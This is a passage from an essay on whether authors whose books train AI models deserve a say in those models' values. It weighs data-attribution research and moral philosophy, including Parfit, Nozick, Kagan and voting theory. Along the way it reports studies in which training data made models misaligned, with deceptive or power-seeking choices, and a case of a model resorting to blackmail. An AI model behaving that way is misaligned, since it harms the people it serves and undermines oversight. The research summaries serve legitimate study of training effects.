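- Removing the fifth with the most estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%.

The researchers repeated each test 12 times with different random choices, so the scores had to predict a real change in behaviour, which makes this firmer evidence than a ranking alone. Removing a random fifth of the examples had almost no effect because the rest taught the same thing, so that result alone might have suggested that the examples didn't matter.

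Very few examples could be enough to misalign a model. Training repeatedly on the most influential 1% of the dataset, about 59 pieces of advice, produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while training on the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

Which examples mattered depended on the model. Scores calculated on another model were generally worse at predicting what would happen to OLMo than OLMo's own scores. For some datasets, two models' rankings were negatively correlated. If the same is true of published works, an author could have a noticeable effect on one company's model and none on another's, and she couldn't use a test on an open model to prove anything about a commercial one.

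She couldn't tell much from reading her own work either. Paulo and colleagues had a model rate the examples for how wrong, overconfident, subtle or harmful they were. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the ratings were much worse than the influence scores at picking out the examples that mattered. The researchers say they can't convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

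All of this concerns fine-tuning on deliberately bad data. A novel used in pretraining is mixed with far more other text, and it rarely gives advice.

### Pretraining against post-training

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training reduced the effect of pretraining text on a model's values but didn't override it. They gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary web text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with added documents about well-behaved AIs. That gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before post-training.

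This post-training was simpler than a commercial developer's, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Few dealt with deception or seeking power, which the test measured. Where post-training didn't cover a subject, the effect of pretraining lasted. Kutasov and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for the blackmail, and their table shows how quickly a developer can change the behaviour once it knows what to work on.

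Post-training can also reverse an effect. The model with extra documents about badly behaved AIs was slightly worse than the ordinary one before post-training, but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has already learned to recognise that behaviour. If that's right, a novel about a murderous computer could make the finished assistant safer. An author therefore can't assume that her work pushed the model towards what it portrays.

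Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got less lasting results with much less text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals.

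The 77% and 40% aren't a fair comparison of the two formats, because the documents gave the model about 27 times as many tokens to learn from. The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and marked the answers, so it may have favoured its own ideas. Still, the later loss counts against the novelist, because the documents came to about 5 million tokens, more than three times the length of her eleven books, and all made the same point.

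Tice and colleagues used far more text than Brazilek and Tidmarsh, which may be why their effect lasted. But they also found that adding 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many tokens throughout. After post-training, the two models were within two percentage points of each other. So a text's influence on a model's values depends partly on when the developer uses it, which its author doesn't control.

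Post-training probably matters less for questions the developer hasn't thought about. A developer has good reason to train hard against blackmail, but it may never have considered whether its assistant should encourage people to forgive their fathers. If so, the assistant's advice could depend more on pretraining, including what thousands of authors have written about fathers. General training in giving balanced advice might equally shape the answer, even if no one intended it to.

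### From a genre to one author

None of these studies isolates the effect of one published author on the values of a deployed model. Grosse and colleagues came closest to identifying a particular work, but they scored its influence on a single answer from a model that had only been pretrained. Tice and colleagues measured a change in behaviour and tracked it through post-training, but they studied the effect of a whole genre or of documents written to order. The Anthropic researchers studied Claude itself, but they used text they had commissioned.

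Applied to values, premise 1 is plausible for most authors if "negligible" means small in proportion. If it means that no test could detect the difference an author makes, nobody has shown that it's true of every author. If it means replaceable, whether the premise is true depends on the author. Clarke's Hal is probably less replaceable than a minor robot in a magazine story, because so many later writers borrowed from the character. Some of Clarke's influence may therefore reach the model through other people's books, and an experiment that removed only Clarke's books would miss it.

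Someone could test the novelist's eleven books fairly cheaply. Pretraining two models from scratch, one with her books and one without, would take 40,000 chip-hours at the scale Tice and colleagues used. But they also tried continuing from a finished pretrained model for another billion tokens. If the cost rises in line with the number of tokens, that takes about

20,000 ÷ 550 ≈ 36 chip-hours

A hundred such runs with her books and a hundred without would take about 7,300 chip-hours, little more than a third of one full run. Averaging the results would cut the standard error of the difference to about a seventh of the variation between single runs. The researchers could then give every model the same post-training, which would take more compute, and ask it hundreds of questions about estranged parents, including some that the novelist wrote.

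The test would favour her, because the model would train on her books last, and text that comes late in pretraining tends to have a larger effect. If the test showed no difference in the model's advice, the objector would have much better evidence about her books than a benchmark score can give. A difference would show that her books can change a model's advice when they come last, but not that they changed the advice of the company's model.

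## Can a contribution too small to notice ground a claim?

If that experiment showed that the novelist's books shift the model's advice by a tiny amount, the company could accept the result and still refuse her a say. It would be relying on premise 2, that a contribution-based claim needs more than a negligible contribution. The premise is appealing when applied to a play. A co-author has a strong claim to help decide how a theatre stages it, someone who supplied one scene has a weaker claim, and someone who corrected a comma seems to have none.

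### Tomato juice in the sea

The best-known example of a claim lost through dilution comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick is discussing the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, for example by ploughing a wild field. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the universe. He then questions the idea itself. If he pours a can of tomato juice into the sea and its molecules spread evenly through the water, does he come to own the sea, or has he "foolishly dissipated" his juice?

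Nobody thinks Nozick would own the sea after pouring his tomato juice into it, even if he made the juice radioactive so that he could check where it went. The company can say the same about a novelist whose eleven novels are in a collection of ten trillion words. If the comparison holds, she wouldn't earn a say even if a perfect method of data attribution could trace her influence into every answer the model gives.

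But Nozick's pourer claims the whole sea, while the novelist wants only a part in deciding how a model behaves. Nozick also considers a more modest version of Locke's idea, in which labour gives people a claim because it makes things more valuable. He asks why they should then get the whole thing and not just the value they added. On this version, a small improvement would still earn a small entitlement.

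Nozick doesn't endorse this idea. He writes that nobody has devised a workable scheme of this kind, and he points out that labour can make a thing worse, as when someone sprays pink enamel on driftwood. Applying the idea to a say over values raises another problem. To work out how much value the novelist's books added, someone must first decide whether a model that encourages people to forgive their fathers is better than one that doesn't, and she wants a say in that decision.

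The sea was also there before the juice, whereas a model can do nothing until it has trained on what people wrote. If a million people each pour a can into an empty tank, no one of them owns all the juice, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them owns any, or that it all belongs to whoever supplied the tank. Mancilla's *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* uses Nozick's example to question breeders' claims to own genetically modified organisms. A breeder who changes a few genes has also added a little of his own to something that mostly existed already. A developer adds far more than that, but if mixing doesn't give the novelist control of the model, it doesn't give the developer control either. The developer needs another argument, such as one based on its ownership of the computers or the work of its engineers.

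### What would be lost without her

Premise 2 can be defended without Locke. In economics, a worker's marginal product is what the firm would lose if that worker left. The economist John Bates Clark argued in 1899 that people tend to earn their marginal product under free competition, and he thought this gave them what they had created. If people deserve what would be lost without them, and the model would be much the same without the novelist's books, she deserves almost nothing.

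A rescue case shows why marginal product is a bad measure of what people deserve. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, who can be lifted out if four people stand on a platform as a counterweight. If exactly four people turn up, all the miners would die if any one of the four left, so each has a marginal product of a hundred lives, which adds up to four hundred. If five turn up, any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the outcome, so each has a marginal product of zero, and by this measure nobody deserves credit for saving the miners.

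Parfit can accept these figures because he is asking where a rescuer should go. A fifth person who could save ten other people elsewhere should do that. The figures don't add up to a hundred, which isn't a problem for his question but is a serious one if they are supposed to settle what each person deserves from a joint result.

Authors are usually in the position of the five, because so much text repeats other text. Suppose every doubling of a library adds the same amount to a model's score. The score for N books is then c ln N, where c is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm, and the last book adds about c/N. If each of the N authors gets credit for that much, they get c between them. As a fraction of the library's whole value, this is

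c ÷ (c ln N) = 1 ÷ ln N

For 200,000 books, the marginal products add up to about 8% of what the books contributed together. A rule that rewards only marginal products gives authors none of the other 92%.

The rule also makes what the novelist deserves depend on what other people write. If another writer produced a very similar book, the novelist's marginal product could fall to zero even though she had done nothing differently.

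### Small effects on many people

Behind premise 2 there may be a simpler thought, that an effect nobody could notice can't matter morally. Parfit attacks it in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The mistakes are:

- treating each member of a group as producing an equal share of what the group produces, as if each of the five rescuers had saved twenty miners
- judging an act only by its own effects, when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm or good
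- ignoring very small chances
- ignoring very small effects
- ignoring effects too small for anyone to perceive

Parfit's rejection of equal shares means the novelist can't argue that she made one nine-millionth of the model because she supplied one nine-millionth of the text. The rest of the chapter is more useful to her. When discussing small chances, Parfit imagines engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million risk that a nuclear reactor component will fail disastrously on a given day. With enough reactors and components, a catastrophe would soon occur.

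In Parfit's main case about small effects, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, desperate with thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. A driver will take the cart to the men and share the water out equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, and once the cart has some water in it, no man could notice the difference. If that were a good reason not to add a pint, nobody would have a reason to add one, and the men would stay thirsty. Parfit concludes that each person ought to pour.

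He makes the same point about harm. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

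Parfit took the idea for these cases from Jonathan Glover, who published a similar one in 1975. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. Before the next raid, somebody persuades them that a harm too small to notice is no harm. Each bandit then takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls of a hundred beans, and the villagers go just as hungry. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) calls two cases like this a Glover Pair. In one, each person affects one other person a lot, and in the other, each affects many people very slightly. He argues that if the total effects are the same, there is no moral difference between what people do in the two cases.

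A model's users can be in the villagers' position. Suppose the novelist's books raise the chance that the model tells a user to forgive her father by one in a million. No user could detect that, and no affordable experiment could measure it. If ten million people ask the question, the expected number who get that advice because of her books is

10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

If Parfit is right about Glover Pairs, the author's books have had as much effect as a book that completely changed the model's advice to ten users and didn't change it for anyone else, even though nobody could find ten such users.

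Parfit changed his mind about why small contributions count. In 1984 he preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. One reason for this preference was a case in which only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Pressing his button has the same imperceptible effect as on any other day. Many people think he does nothing wrong, since he isn't part of a group that causes noticeable pain. By 1988 Parfit had decided to explain all these cases by the effects of single acts, which he thought could be real even when nobody perceives them. He asked how it could matter whether other torturers or a flash of lightning had half primed the machines.

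The two explanations differ on redundant work. If a book counts because of what it does together with other books, it can count even though the model would be the same without it. If only its own effect counts, a book that makes no difference counts for nothing, though one with a small effect still counts a little. The company can therefore use Parfit's later view to answer authors whose work is wholly redundant, but not those whose work has a tiny effect.

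### Must somebody make a difference?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also looks at individual acts to find the answer, but he doubts that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. He argues that in every case of this kind, some acts must make a noticeable difference.

Many cases have thresholds. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases seem to change nothing, but a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more chickens. On average, buying a chicken therefore makes one more chicken suffer on a factory farm (1/25 × 25 = 1).

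Kagan then corrects this story, since whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who bought the twenty-fifth chicken. If customers buy exactly 75 chickens, any one of them could have prevented the third order by not buying. If they buy 67, none of them could have changed anything. Even the customer who triggered the second order made no difference, because the next customer would have triggered it instead.

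Kagan offers a proof for cases without an obvious threshold. He imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by an amount supposedly too small to feel. With every switch off, the victim says he isn't in pain. If no switch ever makes a noticeable difference, he must give the same answer after each one is flipped, including the thousandth. But by then he is in agony and says so. At least one switch must therefore make a noticeable difference, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

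Julia Nefsky replied in the same journal later that year that Kagan deals too quickly with an ancient puzzle his proof closely resembles. In the puzzle, taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. "Pain" is vague in the same way as "heap". A victim who is neither clearly in pain nor clearly free of it might answer no at one switch and yes at the next without feeling any different. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that in such cases there may be no fact about whether one more contribution played any causal role.

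Kagan's side of the argument is easier to defend for a language model than for pain. Software calculates the exact probability of each possible next word, so a book that changes that probability changes it by a definite amount, and over enough conversations some answers will differ. Values are vaguer than probabilities. A model that recommends forgiveness in 20% of conversations about estranged fathers probably doesn't have a forgiving disposition, and one that recommends it in 80% probably does, but there may be no single novel that gives the model that disposition. Nefsky's doubt can apply to the disposition even if Kagan is right about the answers.

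Even so, Kagan's argument gives little support to a claim about the past. Before a shopper knows the day's sales, the expected harm to one chicken gives her a reason not to buy. Kagan accepts that this reason would disappear if a reliable caller told her that exactly 66 other chickens would sell. An author asks for a say after her books have either made a difference or not, even if no one can find out which. Having had a small chance of making a difference seems a poor basis for her claim, just as a losing lottery ticket doesn't entitle you to part of the prize.

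Nefsky's own solution doesn't depend on chances. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that people can make real progress towards an outcome without making a difference to it, as some voters suppose they do. In a 2017 paper, she gave a test for this. Roughly, your act can help if, when you act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. So adding a pint to a cart can help if the cart is half-empty, but not if it's already full.

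Whether the novelist's books pass the test depends on how much similar text the company already had when it added them. With thousands of other novels about fathers, the company was probably in no danger of running short, so her books may not have helped even in Nefsky's sense. An author who writes in a language with few published books could pass easily.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo argues that this approach gives problematic results in some cases, and that we may therefore have no reason to help in any. Even if we do sometimes have a reason to act where we seem to make no difference, he thinks it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

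### From a reason to act to a claim

None of these philosophers was asking who should be in charge of the water cart. Suppose all thousand people pour in their pints, and the driver then meets two groups of wounded men and has enough water for only one. A woman who gave a pint had a good reason to give it, however small its effect on each man, but it doesn't follow that she has a right to help choose between the groups. Her reason to give it came from the men's thirst, and they would be just as thirsty if the driver decided alone.

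You might connect the two by arguing that people who share responsibility for what a thing does should share control over it. If the novelist were partly to blame for a model's cruel advice, it would seem unfair to give her no part in correcting it. But Parfit's principles about groups don't make her responsible, because they apply to people who know what the group can do and believe that enough others will join in. She wrote most of her novels before anyone trained a large language model, so she couldn't have known or believed this when she wrote them. In the 1988 draft, Parfit also says that if anyone deserves blame, it can only be for what they intended, and she never intended to shape a model. The argument could be stronger for authors who publish now, knowing that companies may train on their books.

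Alternatively, you could hold that people who make something together each have a right to help direct it unless they have given that right up. This principle would support the novelist directly, but it concerns the rights of makers, and nothing in Parfit, Glover or Kagan establishes it.

Their cases remove one reason for believing premise 2. If effects that nobody notices can matter a great deal, the company can't dismiss the novelist's claim just because nobody would notice if her books were missing. It could still argue for a minimum contribution, since consulting her takes time and gives everyone else slightly less influence. Courts refuse to hear disputes over trifles for similar reasons, but a judge who won't hear a case about a penny hasn't ruled that nobody owns it. Likewise, the novelist's claim may not be worth acting on by itself, but she could still have one.

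### Juice that somebody else poured

Nozick's pourer empties his own can, whereas companies mostly took authors' work without asking. If a thief poured your tomato juice into the sea, you would have a complaint that Nozick's pourer doesn't, because the thief should have asked and owes you a can of juice. You still wouldn't own any of the sea or get to decide who may fish in it. The theft supports a right to consent and payment, which is mostly what creators ask for.

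A defender of the novelist could argue that, if the company had asked her permission, she might have agreed only on condition that she help decide how the model talks about families. The company denied her the chance to bargain, so perhaps it owes her what she would have obtained. But a company able to train a nearly identical model without her books would have left them out rather than accept her condition. She lost the power to refuse, and only an author whose work the company couldn't easily replace could plausibly claim to have lost a say as well.

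Some creators fall between the pourer and the victim of theft. Bozenhard describes artists who post their work on Instagram because they need the audience. Meta, which owns Instagram, trains its models on public posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. These artists chose to publish, but not in order to train a model, and they would lose much of their audience if they left. Text also differs from juice because the novelist still has her novels after the company has trained on them. She hasn't foolishly thrown anything away, but she also doesn't need the company to give anything back.

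### When either work would have been enough

A company might admit that an author's books had a large effect on the model and still object that somebody else's would have had the same effect. Suppose that our novelist's books and a rival's are like works A and B, and that either set would have taught the model a certain way of talking about fathers. If being replaceable is enough to deny a writer credit, neither writer gets any, even though the model learned this way of talking from their books.

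The same difficulty arises in murder cases. In one of Parfit's, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Under the usual test of causation, an act causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. The man would have died even if only one of them had fired, so by this test neither shot caused his death. Parfit's 1988 draft cites the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that the test fails in such cases unless we also consider which conditions are sufficient for the result.

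In 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed their approach into a test he called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause of a result if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Even with Y's shot left out, X's shot, a working gun and the victim's position are together sufficient for his death. The gun and the position alone are not, so X's shot is a cause. The same reasoning makes Y's shot a cause.

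The NESS test also implies that all five people on the platform helped to cause the rescue, because any four of them can raise the lift, three can't, and each person belongs to some set of four. Parfit had proposed that the group who together save the miners is the smallest group without whom the miners would have died. With five on the platform, there is no single smallest group, because any two of them fit that description.

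Suppose a model picks up a way of talking only once it has trained on a thousand texts that use it, and the company's collection contains fifty thousand such texts. Each text belongs to some set of exactly a thousand that would fall short without it, so each one is a cause, even though the company could delete 49,000 of them without changing the result.

The test shows whether a text was a cause, not how important a cause it was, so a one-paragraph post could pass as easily as a novel. An objector can still say that each author's contribution was tiny, but can no longer treat "replaceable" as meaning "contributed nothing".

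The result changes if the company could have trained on the rival's books but never did. Her books then aren't among the actual conditions, and only the novelist's books are a cause. Nozick takes a similar view of inventors. Someone else would probably have come up with the same invention later, so he suggests that a patent should expire after roughly the time that would have taken. He also thinks that anyone who independently invents the same thing should be free to use and sell it. He doesn't conclude that the first inventor deserves no patent. By the same reasoning, the fact that others would have written something similar might limit the novelist's claim but wouldn't cancel it.

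The order of training complicates this. If the model has already learned the same thing from one of the two works, the other adds nothing, and chance usually decides which comes first.

Parfit's 1988 draft gives a reason to distrust a claim that depends on how much a book happened to change the model. When two people attempt the same murder and one fails through luck, he thinks they are equally guilty because they intended the same thing. The two novelists seem equal as well, but neither intended to train a model. If they have equal claims, it must be because of what they wrote and how the company used it.

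## Must a say be proportional to contribution?

Even if the novelist's small contribution gives her some claim, the question of how much of a say she should get remains. A threshold rule would give no say to anyone whose contribution falls below a minimum. A proportional rule would give everyone a say in proportion to their contribution, and an equal rule would give the same say to everyone who contributed anything. Premise 2 is a threshold rule, so an objector has to explain why it is better than the other two.

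Imagine a small model that trained on 100 million words from three contributors. A threshold only decides who takes part, so the company must combine it with another rule. Here the threshold is a million words, and everyone above it has an equal say:

| Contributor | Words | Threshold, then equal | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 98.9 million | 50% | 98.9% | 33.3% |
| Novelist | 1.1 million | 50% | 1.1% | 33.3% |
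| Author of one forum post | 100 | none | 0.0001% | 33.3% |

If the novelist had written nine books instead of eleven, the total of 900,000 words would fall below the threshold for a say. Any threshold needs a reason for being set where it is, and the most obvious reason is the work of including more people. One more vote in an online ballot adds almost no work, while one more person on a committee takes up everybody's time. Company law often makes a similar distinction. Someone with a single share can usually vote, but may need far more shares to put a resolution on the agenda. So a minimum contribution is easier to defend for a seat on a committee than for a vote.

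Under the proportional rule, the newspaper would win every vote and the novelist's 1.1% would never matter. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a less lopsided example, in which one person has one vote and three others have two each. A majority is four of the seven votes, and any two of the larger voters have four between them, so the single vote can never change a result. They add that in large electorates, the number of votes a person has is a reasonable measure of their power. That would be true of millions of authors with similar amounts of text, but perhaps not if a few huge archives also had votes.

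The equal rule gives the novelist the same say as someone who once wrote a hundred words on a forum. Companies have trained models on so much of the public internet that this rule could give a say to billions of people, so in practice it might differ little from giving everyone a vote.

### Shareholders and cooperatives

Shareholders usually have one vote per share. In a company with 15 billion shares, the owner of one share has one fifteen-billionth of the votes, and that vote is still counted. Most cooperatives instead give each member one vote, however much capital they have put in. Many consumer cooperatives also divide their surplus according to how much each member has bought, so a member can get a tiny payment and an equal vote. An AI company therefore can't argue that the novelist deserves a tiny say because she would deserve only a tiny fee.

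In both examples, the vote belongs to people who are involved now, rather than to people who earned it by contributing. Someone who buys a share on the stock exchange gets the vote even though the money goes to the previous owner and the company receives nothing. A founder who sells all her shares loses her vote, even if she did more than anyone to build the company, and a cooperative member who resigns loses hers too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite shareholder voting as an example of giving people power in proportion to what they have at stake.

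### Does a small share rule out a vote?

In a national election, each person's part in the decision is minute. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. This could happen only if the vote in that person's state was tied and the winner needed that state, so they multiplied the probability that a state would be necessary for victory by the probability of a tie there in that case. Using forecasts from the week before the election, they estimated the chance at about 1 in 60 million for an average voter, and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a single vote was most likely to matter.

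Nobody concludes from these odds that Americans shouldn't have a vote, or that New Mexicans have six times as good a claim to one as the average citizen. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that a vote's chance of being decisive can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. The proof applies to elections whose result isn't a foregone conclusion and that have a single level, unlike the American one. It assumes that the probabilities of the different vote shares rise to one peak and then fall. In a larger electorate each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people, so the expected value of voting needn't shrink.

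We can compare a vote with a book. Suppose a book has 130,000 tokens and the training collection has 15 trillion, as Meta's did for Llama 3. The book's share of the text is

130,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 9 parts in a billion

If all 8 billion people in the world voted on something, the book's share of the training text would be about 70 times larger than each person's share of the vote. About 131 million people voted in the 2008 election, so each ballot was nearly 8 parts in a billion. One ordinary novel is therefore about as large a share of the training text as one ballot was of that election, and our novelist's eleven books are equivalent to about twelve ballots.

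So a contribution's small size alone doesn't rule out a say. If the company tells the author of a single novel that 9 parts in a billion is too little for a say, it must explain why a slightly smaller fraction is enough to give a voter one.

The voter's 8 parts in a billion is the size of the say she receives, while the novel's 9 parts in a billion is the size of a contribution, which its author offers as a reason for receiving a say. States give people a vote because they are citizens or because the result affects them, regardless of how much they have contributed. An eighteen-year-old who has never paid tax has the same vote as a retired surgeon. The comparison with elections therefore shows that giving someone a tiny say isn't absurd, but it doesn't show that a tiny contribution earns one. The novelist's share of the influence on the model's values could also be much larger than her share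 of the text, or zero.

### Power in proportion to stakes

*Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) gives two classic answers to the question of who should have a vote on the laws, which are everybody the laws affect and everybody subject to them. It suggests treating the second group as a subset of the first. Neither answer mentions contribution.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey turn the first answer into a general rule that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects her interests, meaning whatever makes her life go well. A stake therefore needn't be financial, and strong feelings about a decision aren't enough to create one. On this view, equal votes suit a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in how their country is run. People with no stake should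 have no formal power, which is why a town's residents decide its local affairs without asking the rest of the country.

They give three reasons for the rule. When stakes differ, it respects people more than equal votes do, because equal votes let people who hardly care about an issue overrule those whose lives depend on it. It gives people more control over their own lives. It also leads to better decisions. Suppose a change to a model's advice would slightly please 60 people and harm 40 others, and each person harmed has three times as much at stake as each person pleased. The change wins by 60 to 40 with equal votes but loses by 120 to 60 if votes are weighted by stake.

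Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. If everyone votes according to their interests, and votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose, the option with the greatest total benefit always wins. The calculation can give extra importance to benefits for the worst off. But each pair of options needs its own weights, because someone may have a lot at stake in the choice between A and B and hardly anything in the choice between B and C.

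This rule makes contribution irrelevant. A man who has never published a word but asks the model every week whether to call his father has a stake in its answer, so he should have some power over it. Charles Dickens wrote far more than most living novelists, but a model's advice presumably can't affect his interests now, so he should have none. A rule based on contribution would have to specify whether his share lapses or passes to somebody else. If Brighouse and Fleurbaey are right, the company has been giving the novelist the wrong reason for refusing her a say. Her small contribution shouldn't matter, because she would have no better claim if she had written half the training data.

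An author's contribution might give her a stake if readers took the model's advice to be hers, or if its imitations cost her sales. She may also have an interest in what becomes of her life's work, if that is part of what makes a writer's life go well. But the size of this interest wouldn't depend on how much her books changed the model. A poet who spent thirty years on one short book could have a larger stake than a newspaper with a vast archive.

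The novelist also can't remove her books from a model already trained on them, whereas a user who dislikes the model's advice can switch to another. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the freedom to leave can sometimes replace a vote, mainly in large, anonymous groups where people don't need to explain complicated preferences. Lacking that freedom doesn't give her a stake, but if she already has one, it strengthens her case for a vote.

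### Who is affected, and how much?

Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains why states give votes mainly to people who live inside their borders. Neighbours used to have more frequent and more important dealings with one another than with distant strangers, so living nearby was a good sign of who would be affected. It no longer is, because states now affect distant people through wars, trade and much else. He concludes that strongly affected foreigners should also have a vote. A company whose model answers questions all over the world affects distant people too, so by the same reasoning the people with a claim to a say in its values would be spread around the world.

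Goodin uses the effects of decisions to settle who should have a vote, but not how many votes each person should have. Citizens have one vote each even though some laws affect them much more than others, and he would keep this practice in a larger electorate. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that if the right to take part rests on interests, it is not at all obvious that everyone's right should be equal.

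Goodin and Ana Tanasoca earlier proposed giving everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they liked. The novelist could use all of hers on advice about families and leave coding to others. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, think each decision should instead have its own weights, based only on how much it affects each person. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by each person's stake, all three pass, and everyone gets what they most wanted.

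They consider the worry that their rule would favour the rich, who have interests in more things. They answer that having a large sum of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that control over one's own life matters more to people who have little of it. A defender of votes in proportion to contribution can't easily give this answer, because a publisher with a large back catalogue has contributed more text than a poor poet, however little it needs the extra power.

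None of this refutes the novelist's claim. We don't usually think a theatre's audience should outvote the playwright, although there are more of them and the play affects them all. But the playwright's say doesn't seem to depend on how much of the evening's success was due to the script. If makers have a claim of their own, we need another reason to think it should be proportional to their contribution.

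### A royalty scheme as a model for votes

To give authors a say in proportion to their contribution, a company would need to measure each author's contribution. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for paying copyright owners. For a given output, such as a picture, the method estimates how likely a model would have been to produce it if trained only on one group of owners' work and public-domain material. The logarithm of that probability is the group's score. After every possible group is scored, Shapley's rule divides the credit by averaging how much each owner adds to the score over every order in which the owners could be added. Each owner then gets that share of what a user pays for the picture, minus whatever the company keeps.

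In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on different combinations of five collections of text. When they asked which collections had helped it produce a medical abstract, a database of medical abstracts scored highest. A collection of European Parliament proceedings, much of it in other languages, had a negative score. For a set of simple mathematical problems, every collection except Wikipedia scored very low or negative.

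Wührl and colleagues treat this scheme as one answer to the question of what attribution is for. They note that a blanket licence may be enough to pay some authors without measuring each one's contribution, whereas an author who wants a reputation needs credit for her own work. They think creators, users and companies should negotiate the purpose and method of attribution for each use. That works for a royalty, because authors can bargain over a fee before anyone has calculated their shares. But if attribution scores decided who gets a say, authors would need some say in choosing the method before they had any scores.

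The scheme also has a gap that matters more for votes than for money. It doesn't settle how much the company should keep for its computers and engineers. Wang and colleagues suggest including the company in the calculation as another contributor, one without whom the data is worth nothing. We can try this on works A, B and C, where A and B taught the model the same thing, worth 6 points, and C taught it something else, worth 3. The company now gets credit for the value of whichever works came before it in each order. Averaged over every order, the shares are:

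- company: 5.5 points
- C: 1.5 points
- A and B: 1 point each

The company has 61% of the total. In general, its share is exactly half if the works don't overlap at all and more if they repeat one another, so it would never lose to the authors in a majority vote weighted by these shares. Giving people power in proportion to their contributions could therefore leave the company with as much control as it has now.

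### Choosing the scores

Even without the company's share, somebody has to make choices that the mathematics doesn't settle. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that equally defensible choices can shift credit from one contributor to another. Shapley's rule and leave-one-out both average what an item adds to various sets of other items, and differ only in how much weight they give to sets of each size. Another method, the Banzhaf value, gives every set the same weight.

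Choosing a rule is only part of the problem, because any rule that uses small sets requires an estimate of how good a model would be if it had trained on almost no data. Nobody would build such a model, so the company's normal practice can't supply that estimate. One analyst might simplify the training method for very small sets, and another might treat any model trained on a dataset below a certain size as worthless. Diehl and Wilson found a widely available software package that ignores sets of fewer than five items by default, whatever the task.

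This can change the result even in our small example. Suppose the company decides that a model trained on only one of the three works is worthless, and leaves every other score as it was. The Shapley values of A, B and C change from 3 points each to 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The finished model is the same, but C's author now has 44% of the votes instead of a third.

Diehl and Wilson also describe how a biased analyst could, with few resources, search the defensible choices for one that favours particular contributors. A company could do this to reward authors who already agreed with it. Even an honest company would have no principled way to show that its choice was right.

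The scores also depend on the question. A novelist's books would probably score higher on estranged fathers than on tax. That needn't be fatal, since Angell and Huseby also want each decision to have its own weights. The novelist could have more votes on family advice and hardly any on tax. But somebody would have to decide which questions counted as family advice, and a list mostly about inheritance might favour lawyers.

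Scores can also change from one model to the next, as they did for the examples of bad advice that Paulo and colleagues studied. When a company replaced its model, some authors could gain votes and others lose them, though none had written anything new. A royalty that varies like this is a nuisance, but most writers are used to irregular income. It would be harder to justify taking away someone's vote because the company changed its training data.

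### Negative scores and unwelcome influence

Wang and colleagues replace negative scores with zero before they divide the money. This is reasonable for royalties, since nobody wants to send the European Parliament a bill. For votes it has a strange effect. Suppose the model currently advises people to forgive their fathers, and the company scores three novelists on how much their books made that answer more likely:

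| Novelist | Score | Votes after replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | 75% |
| Second | +1 | 25% |
| Third | −4 | none |

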